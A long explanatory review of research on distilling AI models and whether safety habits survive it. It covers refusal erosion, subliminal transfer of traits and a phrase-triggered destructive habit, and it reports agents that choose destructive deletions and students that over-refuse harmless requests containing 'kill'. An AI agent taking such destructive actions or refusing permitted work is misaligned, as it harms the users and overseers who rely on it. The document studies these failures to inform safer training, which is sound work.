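| Reinforcement → reinforcement | 45.7% | 0.088 | 7.3% | 0.050 |

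The best predictor of the blind-spot share was the student's variance, which is how much its confidence changed when Osooli and colleagues repeated the teacher's labelling three times. The rank correlation between the two was 0.93, or 0.89 without the extreme case of 45.7%. The covariance between student and teacher was a weaker predictor, with a correlation of 0.60. An engineer can calculate the student's variance without any correct labels, so it would be a convenient warning sign.

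This finding is tentative because it rests on eight settings, and Osooli and colleagues call the correlations exploratory. On HH-RLHF, the student with the highest variance didn't have the most blind-spot errors. How the teacher had learned also mattered, perhaps because it changed which questions the teacher was unsure about.

A more basic problem is that the students did about as well as guessing. They favoured the wrong answer on between 2,339 and 2,802 of the 5,000 test items, so their accuracy was between 44% and 53%. These results therefore provide little evidence about students that have overtaken a teacher.

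The measure also misses lost safeguards. Suppose the server assistant is 90% confident, correctly, that it should stop at an odd log, while its student is 90% confident that it should continue. The student's error doesn't count because the teacher isn't uncertain. Osooli and colleagues also tried a broader measure that adds cases where both models are confidently wrong, but it misses this error too. An engineer could find lost safeguards in the same data by counting the cases where the student gives the correct answer a probability below 0.25 and the teacher gives it a probability above 0.75.

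### When the inputs change

A student that overtakes its teacher on familiar inputs may not do so on unfamiliar ones. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* that ordinary weak-to-strong training often leaves the student worse than its teachers when the input distribution shifts.

The proposed remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak teachers and learns how much weight to give each while training the student. Across image classification, text classification and preference tasks, it beat the alternatives by over 30% on shifted data and at least matched them on ordinary data.

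This seems to conflict with the result in which the student scored 75% on rewritten sentences and its teacher scored 72%. The kind of shift may explain the difference. A Shakespearean version of a sentence keeps its meaning, so a student with better English can still interpret it correctly. Other shifts may produce inputs that the teachers label badly.

RAVEN gave more weight to the more accurate teachers, and Jeon and colleagues take this as a sign that it can identify trustworthy supervision. This inference is reasonable for common errors. But when dangerous cases are rare, the most accurate teacher may be one that never flags them, as in the earlier example of server commands.

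*Trust Functions* describes a method that scores individual labels instead of whole teachers and uses those scores to filter the training data. Students trained on the filtered data matched, and sometimes beat, students trained on correct labels. The tests covered world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, and they don't show what such a filter does to a rare warning.

### Detecting danger and avoiding it

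*A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (Ye, Xiao and Hui, 2025) tested tasks closer to what people usually mean by AI safety, using models from the old GPT-1 and GPT-2 series. In the safety task, a small GPT-2 taught a medium one to sort prompts into safe and unsafe. The teacher was right 72.5% of the time, the student 75.0%, and a student trained on correct labels 86.3%, giving a PGR of only 0.18. Combining the votes of several teachers raised the student to 75.4%, but PGR fell to 0.17 because the teachers had improved as well.

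Some of the student's gain may come from recognising ChatGPT's style rather than danger, because the existing datasets had too few safe prompts and Ye and colleagues used ChatGPT to write more. In the unsafe example they discuss, both teacher and student missed the danger and answered the prompt.

On toxicity, where lower is better, the teacher's text scored 0.259, the student's 0.222 and the ceiling model's 0.200, so the student closed 63% of the gap. The paper reports a PGR of 0.373, but that is the share of the gap that remained. Students also beat their teachers at deciding whether an excerpt from a privacy policy was relevant to a question. *Weak-to-Strong Honesty Alignment via Learning-to-Rank Supervision* (2025) similarly reports that large models became more honest after training with labels from a small honest model.

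Recognising a dangerous request is different from refusing it. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained students on the reasoning and answers that teachers wrote for harmful and harmless requests. The teachers had 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and the students had 0.5 to 14 billion, so some students were much larger than their teachers.

Larger teachers gave safer answers, but their students weren't reliably safer. By contrast, *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter student resisted attacks far better after learning from much stronger models than from its own output. Strong teachers can help, but a teacher's size doesn't predict how much.

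Small teachers could also reduce a student's general performance. The 14-billion-parameter student lost 48–57% of its performance on general tests when it learned from the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. It copied the weak teacher's reasoning and got worse instead of overtaking it.

Pathmanathan and Huang also sampled eight answers to each harmful request. In many of the cases where a student had first answered unsafely, more than half of its eight answers were safe. Its unsafe answers were also more similar than its safe ones to the answers it gave before training. The lapses therefore seem to come from the student's behavior before training rather than from the teacher's errors.

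A student's earlier safety training can also protect it. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, trained students on harmless text written by teachers of the same size. Attack prompts succeeded 1% and 4% of the time against two teachers with intact refusals, and 2% and 6% of the time against their students. But teacher and student started as the same safety-trained model, so the student could already refuse harmful requests. With only 100 test prompts, the differences also amount to just one or two answers. When König and colleagues deliberately weakened the teachers' refusals, the students became much easier to attack, though less so than the teachers.

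### Agents

An agent can refuse every obviously harmful request and still make dangerous choices. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of one 32-billion-parameter teacher. In scenarios where an agent must choose between its business goal and a risk of harm to people, one version avoided the harm 56% of the time and the other 25%. The two versions performed almost the same on tests of harmful requests.

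Both teachers then answered the same questions, mostly scientific ones, and Tang and Yen trained smaller students on the correct answers. One student avoided harm 59% of the time when it had learned from the careful teacher and 31% when it had learned from the other. Refusal tests showed no consistent difference between the two teachers' students, so an engineer who relied on those tests could have missed a large change in behaviour.

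Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested a student stronger than its teacher in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*. They gave a 3-billion-parameter agent a habit of deleting things, had it do unrelated safe tasks, and threw out every record that mentioned deletion. An 8-billion-parameter student trained on the remaining records chose a destructive action first in 16% of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2% before training. The rate ranged from 5% to 23% across three training runs, and some of the increase may come from the training format rather than the teacher's habit. The same pairing showed no effect with a milder habit in shell commands.

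A student can also inherit a teacher's cautious habits, including where they are wrong. Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to prefer reversible actions and used a student of the same size. On tasks where deletion was the correct action, the student chose a reversible action 83% of the time, compared with 1% for an untrained model. The server assistant's blanket refusal of anything containing "kill" is a habit of this kind.

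Students don't always inherit a teacher's tendency to refuse too much. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but a more selective kind of on-policy distillation made its student safer without passing on this tendency.

### Can labelled tests measure tacit knowledge?

Experiments on small models, where the correct answers are known, are useful for finding failures. If privacy doesn't transfer between two Pythia models, an engineer shouldn't assume that it will transfer between larger ones. Successes in these experiments are weaker evidence because they depend on conditions that tacit knowledge doesn't meet.

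Training a safeguard into both models worked best, but someone has to write the safeguard down as a penalty or a set of examples. Nobody can do that for the server assistant's unexplained stops, so the relevant comparison is the one where only the teacher had the safeguard. There, fairness carried over to the student, robustness gave mixed results and privacy was lost. Even that case differs from the server assistant's, because the researchers had put the safeguard into the teacher themselves and knew what to test for.

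Labels have a similar limitation, since annotators can mark only the harms they recognise. In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026), models with 1–2 billion parameters trained on attacks aimed at their own current weaknesses. They did 17.1% better on attack tests than models trained on human labels from PKU-RLHF. If a fixed set of labels misses weaknesses that an automated search can find, it probably also misses dangers that experts notice but can't describe.

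A more direct test would give the teacher a justified habit that depends on a rare sign, hide the sign from whoever trains the student, and score the student only on cases where the sign appears. Dang and colleagues came close to this with a harmful habit, training a teacher to choose destructive actions only when a certain phrase was present. Over three runs, the teacher chose destructive actions in 18%, 35% and 64% of tasks with the phrase, and in 6–12% of tasks without it. Its students showed no evidence of having learned the condition, as their rates with and without the phrase differed by one percentage point or less.

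Dang and colleagues caution that the teacher may have learned the habit too weakly to pass it on. But stopping when logs look odd is also a habit that depends on a cue, so this null result is a reason to test cue-dependent habits separately from general caution.

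## What does distillation carry over, and what does it leave behind?

Dang and colleagues could look for the missing habit because they had trained it into the teacher themselves. Developers who distil an ordinary model usually check only that the student scores about as well as its teacher on the main task. This check relies on what Wang calls the *retention assumption*, that a student with matching scores must have kept whatever made the teacher's answers reliable. Experiments show several ways in which this assumption fails.

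### Off-metric loss

A ball and an upright cylinder can cast the same round shadow. Wang describes distillation as a *lossy projection* in a similar sense. Training and testing compare teacher and student on a few kinds of output, and nothing forces them to match on the rest. (In Li and Cai's theory, the projection came from what the student could represent. Here it comes from what the developer chose to compare.)

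Wang's measure of what goes missing is the *off-metric loss*. For a capability $c$, such as stopping when a log looks odd,

$$\Delta_c(T,S;\mathcal{D}_c) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_c}\Bigl[d_c\bigl(\phi_c(T,x),\,\phi_c(S,x)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_c$ is a set of inputs on which the capability matters, $\phi_c$ is an observable sign of the capability, and $d_c$ measures how far apart teacher $T$ and student $S$ are. The formula averages that distance over $\mathcal{D}_c$ rather than over ordinary inputs.

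Suppose the server assistant stops at every odd log and its student stops at one in ten. If $\phi_c$ is 1 for a stop and 0 otherwise, the off-metric loss is 0.9. If odd logs come up once in 2,000 tasks, the difference averaged over all tasks is 0.00045, which is too small to notice.

A large value isn't always bad. A student that carries out every "kill" request the assistant refused has a loss of 1.0 on those requests, and it has improved. Wang therefore asks developers to sort the differences into harmful losses, acceptable narrowing, intended corrections and differences they haven't measured. The proposed *Distillation Loss Statement* has eight items, which an engineer might fill in like this:

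| Item | Possible answer for the server assistant's student |
|---|---|
| Deployment context | Changes databases and restarts services unattended |
| Primary metric | Share of tasks completed |
| Critical capabilities outside the metric | Taking snapshots; stopping at odd logs |
| Preservation targets | The teacher's commands, and the points where it stopped |
| Stress distributions | Failed database changes; logs at which the teacher stopped |
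| Observed or unmeasured losses | Stops at only one in ten of those logs; nobody measured which risky commands the teacher avoids |
| Accepted losses or intended divergences | Drops the slow editing routine and the refusals of "kill" |
| Deployment implication | Needs a person's approval before it changes a live database |

Wang's paper argues for a reporting practice but doesn't test whether it prevents harm. It does cite one broader comparison, MetaCompress, which tests distilled code models by altering programs in ways that shouldn't affect the answer and checking whether teacher and student still behave alike. MetaCompress found discrepancies of up to 62% that didn't show up in accuracy.

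The harder problem with tacit knowledge is assembling $\mathcal{D}_c$, since nobody can say what makes a log odd. The engineer can start from the logs at which the teacher stopped, but these would miss dangers that the teacher avoids without visibly stopping.

### How much comes from the teacher?

A student that improves after distillation hasn't necessarily learned anything from its teacher. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained 4,189 models to find out how much it learns. In their main experiments, teacher and student had the same design and the same starting weights, so the student could in principle have matched the teacher exactly. They compared each student with two controls:

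- An independent model with the same starting weights, trained only on the correct labels and in a different order. It shows how far two models agree just because they have learned the same task.
- A student trained exactly like the real one, except that its "teacher" gives every possible answer the same probability. Such a teacher contains no information, but it does discourage overconfidence, which can improve accuracy by itself.

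Knowledge counted as transferred only if, on most of the similarity measures, the student resembled the teacher significantly more than both controls did.

| Task | Independent model | Real teacher | Uninformative teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 95.2% | 95.4% | 95.7% |
| Photos (TinyImageNet, altered training images) | 64.0% | 64.4% | 65.7% |
| Spoken words (SpeechCommands) | 87.0% | 88.7% | 89.2% |
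| City sounds (UrbanSound8K) | 79.5% | 79.6% | 80.8% |
| Photos (ImageNet, smaller student) | 68.0% | 70.3% | 68.4% |
| Next character of Shakespeare | 57.4% | 58.3% | 57.8% |

These accuracies are averages over ten runs, with one teacher per task. The last two columns use the best of three weights on the teacher term. On four of the six tasks, a teacher with no knowledge of the task produced the most accurate student. Some of the differences are small, but they are enough to show that higher accuracy after distillation is poor evidence that the student gained knowledge from the teacher.

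When distillation did transfer knowledge, much of what the student learned was the teacher's mistakes. Mason-Williams and colleagues split the test questions by whether the teacher had answered correctly, then measured how much more often the student agreed with the teacher than the best control did. On the Shakespeare task, the gap was up to 10 percentage points where the teacher was wrong and just over 2 where it was right.

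Relying more on the teacher strengthened the effect. An independent model disagreed with the teacher on 25% of the Shakespeare characters. With weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the teacher term, the student disagreed on 24%, 20% and 18%, and a growing share of the added agreement was on characters the teacher got wrong.

Some of the imbalance would appear even if students had no bias toward errors, because agreement has more room to rise on the teacher's wrong answers. Suppose a teacher answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and an independent model agrees with it on 54 of those 60 and on 16 of the other 40. Agreement could then rise on only 6 correct answers but on 24 wrong ones. Two models trained on the same labels already share most of what can be learned from them, so what is distinctive about the teacher is mainly in the answers that differ from the labels.

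A comparison on TinyImageNet supports this. The first set of teachers fitted 99.98% of the training labels, so their outputs on the training photos added almost nothing to the labels. Students agreed with these teachers' mistakes only about 0.2 points more than the control did. Mason-Williams and colleagues then trained new teachers on randomly altered photos. These teachers scored about 64% on the test, up from 61%, but fitted only 84% of the training labels. Their students agreed with the teachers' mistakes about 12 points more than the control did. The better teachers passed on more errors because their outputs on the training data contained more information that wasn't in the labels.

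This is less discouraging for safety than it looks, because "wrong" in these experiments means different from the label. If a server task is labeled "completed", stopping counts as wrong even when it is justified, so a student that learns its teacher's departures from the labels could also learn to stop. But these teachers were wrong on between 5% and over 40% of the test, and a habit that appears once in 2,000 tasks gives the student far less to learn from.

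Larger students copied more from the teacher. When the student's width grew from a tenth of the teacher's to the same size, the extra agreement on correct answers grew about 2.4 times and the extra agreement on mistakes grew more than 5 times. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer mistakes, but their students were stronger than their teachers and had already learned a great deal from pretraining. The students here started from scratch and were never larger than the teacher. A student probably needs knowledge of its own to resist a teacher's errors, and extra capacity without that knowledge gives it more room to store them.

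### Hard and rare classes

*Teacher's pet*, an older paper by Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021), found a similar problem hidden by an average. They distilled an image classifier into another of the same size. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photo, the student's average accuracy was 0.4 points higher than with ordinary training, but its accuracy on the ten worst classes was 2.6 points lower. Those ten classes make up 1% of the total, so this lowered the average by only 0.026 points.

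| Data | Change in average accuracy | Change for the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | +0.4 | −2.6 (ten worst classes) |
| CIFAR-100, balanced classes | +1.9 | +3.3 (worst class) |
| CIFAR-100, some classes made rare | +2.2 | −1.5 (worst class) |
| CIFAR-10, some classes made rare | +1.9 | +4.4 (worst class) |
| US census data | +3.1 | −5.9 (Asian men) |

The two CIFAR-100 rows suggest that rarity causes the loss, since the result on the same set of photos changed from a gain to a loss when some classes had few examples. But in CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, the worst class improved even when some classes were rare. Rarity alone therefore doesn't predict a loss. A model can sometimes learn a class from a few clear examples.

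Lukasik and colleagues traced the losses to confident mistakes. They sorted the classes of the unbalanced CIFAR-100 into ten groups by the teacher's accuracy. In five of them, the teacher on average gave some wrong answer a higher probability than the right one, and the student generally did even worse than the teacher. A less confident mistake does less harm because the teacher gives the right answer more probability.

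They reduced the damage by giving the teacher less weight on classes it handled badly, and in many cases this kept the overall gain. Finding those classes required labelled examples held back from training. For a warning sign that appears once in 2,000 cases, the engineer would seldom have enough held-back examples to tell whether the teacher was reliable.

### What the student's confidence refers to

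A model is *calibrated* if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. An engineer needs calibration to set a threshold for stopping, such as the 1% chance of danger in the earlier example. An accurate model isn't necessarily calibrated, and the kind of teacher output used in training affects calibration.

Busbridge and colleagues compared students trained on the teacher's full probabilities with students trained only on its most likely answer. Those trained only on the most likely answer became calibrated to the teacher, so when such a student is 90% confident in an answer, the teacher would give that answer about 90% of the time. The student's confidence may therefore be a poor guide to whether the answer is true. A student of the server assistant could be almost certain that it should refuse a "kill" request, since its teacher always does. Students trained on the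 full probabilities were not calibrated to the teacher's top answer, and neither were models trained on ordinary data.

Using only the top answer can also remove a precaution entirely. The teacher that stops 30% of the time at an ambiguous log is most likely to carry on, so a dataset of its most likely actions never shows it stopping. If the engineer samples the teacher's actions instead, about 30% of the records for such logs show a stop. If the student trains on the probabilities themselves, the target for every such log includes the 30% chance of stopping, but these logs still have little weight in the average loss when they are rare.

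### Harmless training can weaken refusals

Distillation can also remove safeguards that the student already had. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, 2026) started with three small models whose developers had trained them to refuse harmful requests, and distilled a larger model from the same family into each. They used a public set of ordinary, harmless instructions and gave equal weight to the teacher's probabilities and the dataset's reference answers.

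They did this in two formats. The chat format used a *chat template*, which wraps each request in the special markers a chatbot uses to show who is speaking. The plain format left the markers out. All the students then took safety tests in the chat format. The table shows the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful response on two of the tests, SORRY-Bench and HarmBench.

| Student | Test | Before distillation | After, plain format | After, chat format |
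|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | SORRY-Bench | 27% | 27% | 31% |
| | HarmBench | 12% | 30% | 40% |
| Gemma 2, 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16% | 19% | 51% |
| | HarmBench | 12% | 14% | 20% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36% | 35% | 41% |
| | HarmBench | 18% | 18% | 31% |

The chat format also made the students most useful. On a 0–100 measure of how closely their answers to ordinary instructions matched reference answers, the Llama student's score rose from about 20 to 25 with the plain format and to 29 with the chat format. An engineer choosing by usefulness would have picked the least safe version of each of the three models.

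The training data contained no harmful requests, so it included no examples of compliance or refusal, and the training loss didn't penalise students that stopped refusing. Budathoki and colleagues also measured the direction in the model's internal activity that best separates harmful from harmless requests. Its cosine similarity with the original direction, where 1 means no change, was 0.97–0.99 after training in the plain format and 0.53–0.75 after training in the chat format.

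They conclude that the student's format is the main cause, but their follow-up experiment suggests that the student's and teacher's formats act in combination. The Gemma model's rate on SORRY-Bench was 18% when only the student used the chat template and 17% when only the teacher did, and it reached 51% only when both did. For Llama on HarmBench, the two mixed settings gave 13% and 11%, while even using the plain format for both gave 30%.

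Training in the plain format seems to protect refusals partly because the tests use a different format. When Budathoki and colleagues also ran the two tests in the plain format, the students trained on plain text were less safe than the original models in five of six comparisons. For Gemma on SORRY-Bench, the rate rose from 20% to 41%. Much of the loss in safety therefore shows up on inputs that resemble the training data, so an engineer who trains in one format and tests only in another could miss it.

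### Copying refusals from a safer teacher

Including harmful requests and having a safe teacher refuse them does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this with OpenAI's o1-mini, which gave unsafe answers to only 3.1% of the test prompts. They trained three smaller models on its responses to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages, then tested these students on a different set of harmful prompts, also in ten languages.

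| Student | Unsafe answers before | After training on all responses | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The increase for Llama was not statistically significant. The other two increases were significant and held up when Zhang and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds. Three larger models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also became less safe, by 0.9 to 8.4 points.

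Another model classified 57% of o1-mini's responses as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" responses, which dealt with a sensitive subject carefully without giving harmful help, such as by discussing controversial history or explaining which of several options was safe. When Zhang and colleagues left out the boundary responses (last column), two of the three students ended up safer than they had started, and the damage to Gemma's safety shrank by more than half.

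A plausible explanation is that the teacher decides case by case how much it can safely discuss, but the student is trained only on the resulting text. The student therefore learns to discuss dangerous subjects without learning where the teacher would stop. Flat refusals are much easier to copy because they look the same whatever the reason for them.

The students became safer without the teacher's careful responses, even though those probably required the most judgment. The safety test consists of harmful prompts, so a student that refused everything would get a perfect score. The trained students didn't refuse everything, since they could still solve school mathematics problems, although accuracy fell from 70% to 61% for Llama and from 92% to 88% for Qwen after training on simple refusals. But the safety test can't distinguish a student that has learned what is dangerous from one that has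 learned to refuse whenever a subject sounds sensitive, much as the server assistant does with "kill".

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The results so far suggest that a student usually learns only what the training data shows, but sometimes learns more. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher a trait, such as a liking for owls, and had it write only sequences of numbers. They removed any reference to the trait, but a student trained on the numbers still acquired it. This subliminal learning occurred when teacher and student came from the same base model, but generally not when they came from different ones.

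A short calculation shows why a shared origin matters, and Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version. Let $f(x;\theta)$ be a network's output for input $x$ when its weights are $\theta$. Teacher and student both start from the weights $\theta_0$, and some training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. The teacher's output becomes approximately

$$f(x;\theta_0) + J_x\Delta$$

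where the matrix $J_x$ describes how the output for $x$ responds to each weight. Now the student takes one small training step, of size $\eta$, to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. Its weights change by

$$\delta = \eta\,J_x^{\top}J_x\,\Delta$$

To see whether this step goes the same way as the teacher's change, take the inner product of the two:

$$\Delta\cdot\delta = \eta\,\lVert J_x\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

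This can't be negative, whatever $x$ is. If the teacher got its trait from one small training step, the student's step moves the student towards the trait or leaves it where it was, even if $x$ is a list of numbers. The argument doesn't hold for a student with different starting weights, because its $J_x$ is different.

The calculation holds only for small changes and doesn't say how much of a trait will transfer. König and colleagues measured that in their refusal experiment, where each student was a fresh copy of the original model. They weakened the teacher to five different degrees and trained a student on its answers to 1,000 harmless prompts each time, while a control student learned from the unaltered teacher. Their *transfer ratio* compares the change in the student with the change in the teacher:

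$$\tau = \frac{\text{student of altered teacher} - \text{control student}}{\text{altered teacher} - \text{unaltered teacher}}$$

Each term is the percentage of 100 harmful test prompts that produced an unsafe answer. A ratio of 0 means nothing transferred, and 1 means the student changed as much as the teacher.

| Weakening of the teacher | Llama 2, 7B: teacher | Student | $\tau$ | Qwen 2.5, 7B: teacher | Student | $\tau$ |
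|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 1% | 2% | – | 4% | 6% | – |
| Second level | 14% | 1% | −0.08 | 23% | 12% | 0.32 |
| Third level | 45% | 5% | 0.07 | 59% | 25% | 0.35 |
| Fourth level | 94% | 25% | 0.25 | 83% | 41% | 0.44 |
| Fifth level | 97% | 33% | 0.32 | 92% | 60% | 0.61 |

The Llama student stayed almost as safe until its teacher's refusals had nearly disappeared, whereas the Qwen student became steadily less safe as its teacher's refusals weakened. An engineer who tested only Llama with a moderately weakened teacher could have wrongly concluded that weakening the teacher does not affect the student's refusals.

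The sizes of these declines are uncertain. At the fifth level, 19% of the Llama teacher's answers to the test prompts were garbled, so some of that student's decline might be due to generally poor training text. König and colleagues also didn't check whether an equally large but unrelated alteration of the teacher would have weakened the students' refusals. The Qwen results are better evidence because they had no garbled answers at any level.

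The control row helps to explain the refusal erosion that Budathoki and colleagues found. König's control students also trained on harmless text but hardly changed. Each learned from a twin whose answers were close to what the student would have written anyway, so training had little to alter. Budathoki and colleagues' students were trained to match a different model and a set of reference answers, and their refusals weakened.

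### A teacher whose censorship did not transfer

CTGT, a San Francisco AI company, tested distillation from DeepSeek V4 Flash to GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, using finance problems as the training data. The teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash, is a Chinese model that avoids or softens answers on subjects sensitive in China.

CTGT's founder describes the test in a forum post, *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship* (cgorlla). To separate censorship from a general reluctance to discuss grim subjects, CTGT wrote 152 pairs of prompts, each with one question about China and a similar one about somewhere else. One pair compared the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four AI models scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores correlated 0.95 with human scores on a sample of 96. On the core political questions, the teacher's scores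 for the two halves of a pair differed by 45 points more than expected. Every student stayed within 1 point of the model it had started from.

In CTGT's experiment, finance training did not install censorship in the student, an American model that started without it. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* overstates this result by reporting it as evidence that distillation can remove censorship. Semafor also notes that CTGT tested only one pair of models, did not test general safety refusals and did not establish why the censorship failed to transfer.

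At least three explanations fit. The models had different starting weights, the training data contained nothing about Chinese politics, and the datasets were small (176 and 181 examples). A preference for owls can pass between models through lists of numbers, so several readers of the post went too far when they objected that the second explanation made the result obvious. To separate the explanations, CTGT would have to change one factor at a time. It plans to repeat the test with a student model of Chinese origin, which would address the difference in starting weights.

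The finding is reassuring if the teacher's habit is censorship, but worrying if the habit is a safeguard. A company that trains a student on a careful teacher's finance work shouldn't expect the student to be as careful in other areas.

### Which inputs, which outputs and whose weights

| Training | Does the data show the behaviour? | Same starting weights? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers from a weakened twin (König and colleagues) | No | Yes | Up to 61% of the weakening transferred |
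| Harmless answers from a larger relative (Budathoki and colleagues) | No | No | The student lost some of its own refusals |
| Finance answers from an unrelated model (cgorlla) | No | No | No sign of the teacher's censorship |
| Responses to harmful prompts from an unrelated model (Zhang and colleagues) | Yes | No | Simple refusals helped two of three students; adding careful responses made them less safe |

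A student most dependably picks up a behaviour when the teacher displays it on inputs like those the student will meet. Even then, the student learns the teacher's outputs and has to infer the rule behind them. If the two models share an origin, a behaviour can also transfer regardless of what the data is about. Otherwise, the teacher's habits have no obvious way to reach the student, though the student may still lose habits of its own.

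The boundary between the two routes isn't perfectly sharp. In the experiment by Dang and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter student became more destructive after learning from a 3-billion-parameter teacher, even though models of different sizes can't have the same starting weights. But the training data came from agents at work, and unlike number sequences, such records may show an agent's general way of working even if they never mention deletion.

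The second route is also less promising for tacit safeguards than the owl result suggests. In the calculation above, the student's step is proportional to $J_x\Delta$, the change that the teacher's training makes to its output on $x$. Weakened refusals are a broad change, which apparently left traces in answers to harmless prompts. But a habit of stopping at one kind of log might not change the teacher's output on any other input. Then $J_x\Delta$ is zero for all those inputs, and the student learns nothing about the habit from them, even if it started from the same weights as the teacher. This would explain why Dang and colleagues' students became generally destructive but showed no evidence of having learned the habit that depended on a phrase.

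For the server assistant, the outcome therefore depends heavily on which records the engineer keeps. Snapshots and the slow editing routine appear in almost every job, so nearly any student will learn both. The refusals and unexplained stops appear only if the records include requests containing "kill" and logs that look odd. Engineers often keep only the jobs that a teacher completed successfully, as Tang and Yen kept only correct answers. That filter would remove every refusal and stop from the training data.

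## How can safety knowledge be told apart from a mistake?

An engineer who keeps the teacher's refusals and unexplained stops in the training data still has to decide which of them the student should learn. Interviews recover only what the teacher can put into words, so researchers have also developed tests that don't need the teacher to explain anything. Some infer hidden dangers from rewards the teacher passed up. Others check whether the teacher's judgments predict outcomes that the recorded facts don't.

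### Rewards the teacher passed up

Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) give the example of two bridges in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. The lower bridge is the quicker way to a goal but has a lion on it, so an expert who knows about the lion takes the upper one. A robot rewarded for speed in a simulator without the lion will take the lower bridge. The robot could have learned to avoid that bridge from the expert's detour, without knowing why.

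*Inverse constraint learning* means inferring what a demonstrator treats as forbidden from the rewards it could have taken and did not. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, set it up as a game between two parts of a training program. Write $J(\pi, f)$ for the expected total of a quantity $f$ over one task when the policy $\pi$ chooses the actions. The engineer knows the reward $r$ and has recordings of the demonstrator's policy $\pi_E$. The true constraint $c^*$, which puts a cost on forbidden actions, is unknown, but it belongs to some class of candidates. The game then goes as follows:

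1. The program starts with any candidate constraint $c$.
2. The *policy player* finds the policy with the highest reward $J(\pi, r)$ among those that cost no more than the demonstrator, so that $J(\pi, c) \le J(\pi_E, c)$.
3. The *constraint player* looks at every policy found so far and picks the candidate that makes them cost as much as possible compared with the demonstrator.
4. The policy player searches again under the new candidate, and the two keep alternating.

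In the bridge example, the policy player first takes the lower bridge. Crossing it is the clearest difference from the expert's behavior, so the constraint player penalizes it. In the next round, the policy player takes the upper bridge.

Kim and colleagues prove that at least one of the constraints found this way leads to a policy $\pi$ with

$$J(\pi, r) \ge J(\pi_E, r) \qquad\text{and}\qquad J(\pi, c^*) - J(\pi_E, c^*) \le \bar\epsilon\, T$$

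Here $T$ is the number of steps in a task, and $\bar\epsilon$ is the constraint player's average *regret*, meaning how much worse its choices did per step than the best single constraint in hindsight. With standard methods for choosing the constraint, $\bar\epsilon$ shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. The student therefore earns at least as much as the demonstrator, and its violations of the true constraint exceed the demonstrator's by an amount that shrinks towards zero with more training.

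The reward guarantee holds because the demonstrator always satisfies the limit in step 2, so the best policy under that limit gets at least as much reward as the demonstrator. For safety, each round's policy has no higher cost than the demonstrator under that round's constraint. By the definition of regret, the policies' excess cost under the best constraint in hindsight is then at most $\bar\epsilon T$ on average. The true constraint is one of the candidates, so the average excess under it can't be larger, and the policy from at least one round must do at least as well as the average.

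The theorem assumes that the true constraint is among the candidates and that the policy player finds the best permitted policy every time. It holds even if the recovered constraint is incorrect or the demonstrator is suboptimal. But it guarantees only that the student will be about as safe as the demonstrator, so if the demonstrator is careless, the student may be too.

This approach is especially useful for rare harms because nobody has to observe the harm. The constraint can apply to the action, such as changing a database without a snapshot, and a student that skips snapshots differs from its teacher on every task. Rare situations are still a problem. Suppose each task has one database change and $\bar\epsilon T$ is 0.01. The theorem then rules out a student that skips more than 1% of the snapshots. But if odd logs appear once in 2,000 tasks, a student that ignores all of them commits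 only 0.0005 more violations per task than its teacher, which the theorem allows.

### One task forbids too much

A constraint learned from a single task usually forbids far more than the danger. Many training methods encourage a policy to vary its actions, so the policy player occasionally visits every state it can reach. The constraint player can then distinguish it from the demonstrator by forbidding every state the demonstrator didn't visit. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, prove that an idealised version of their method eventually rules out all behaviour except the expert's, which means a student trained that way can't surpass its teacher.

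Kim and colleagues narrow the constraint by using several tasks that have different rewards but the same dangers. A robot in a kitchen shouldn't break plates whether it is making toast or washing up, but each job requires it to go to different places. If a demonstrator avoids the sink while making toast but uses it while washing up, the sink isn't forbidden.

One test used a simulated maze whose walls a robot could walk through for a penalty. The demonstrations covered ten tasks with different destinations, and the demonstrators walked around the walls. A constraint learned from one task included false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning a separate constraint for each task and combining the ten didn't work either. A single constraint fitted to all ten tasks at once roughly matched the real walls, although the program had never interacted with the real maze.

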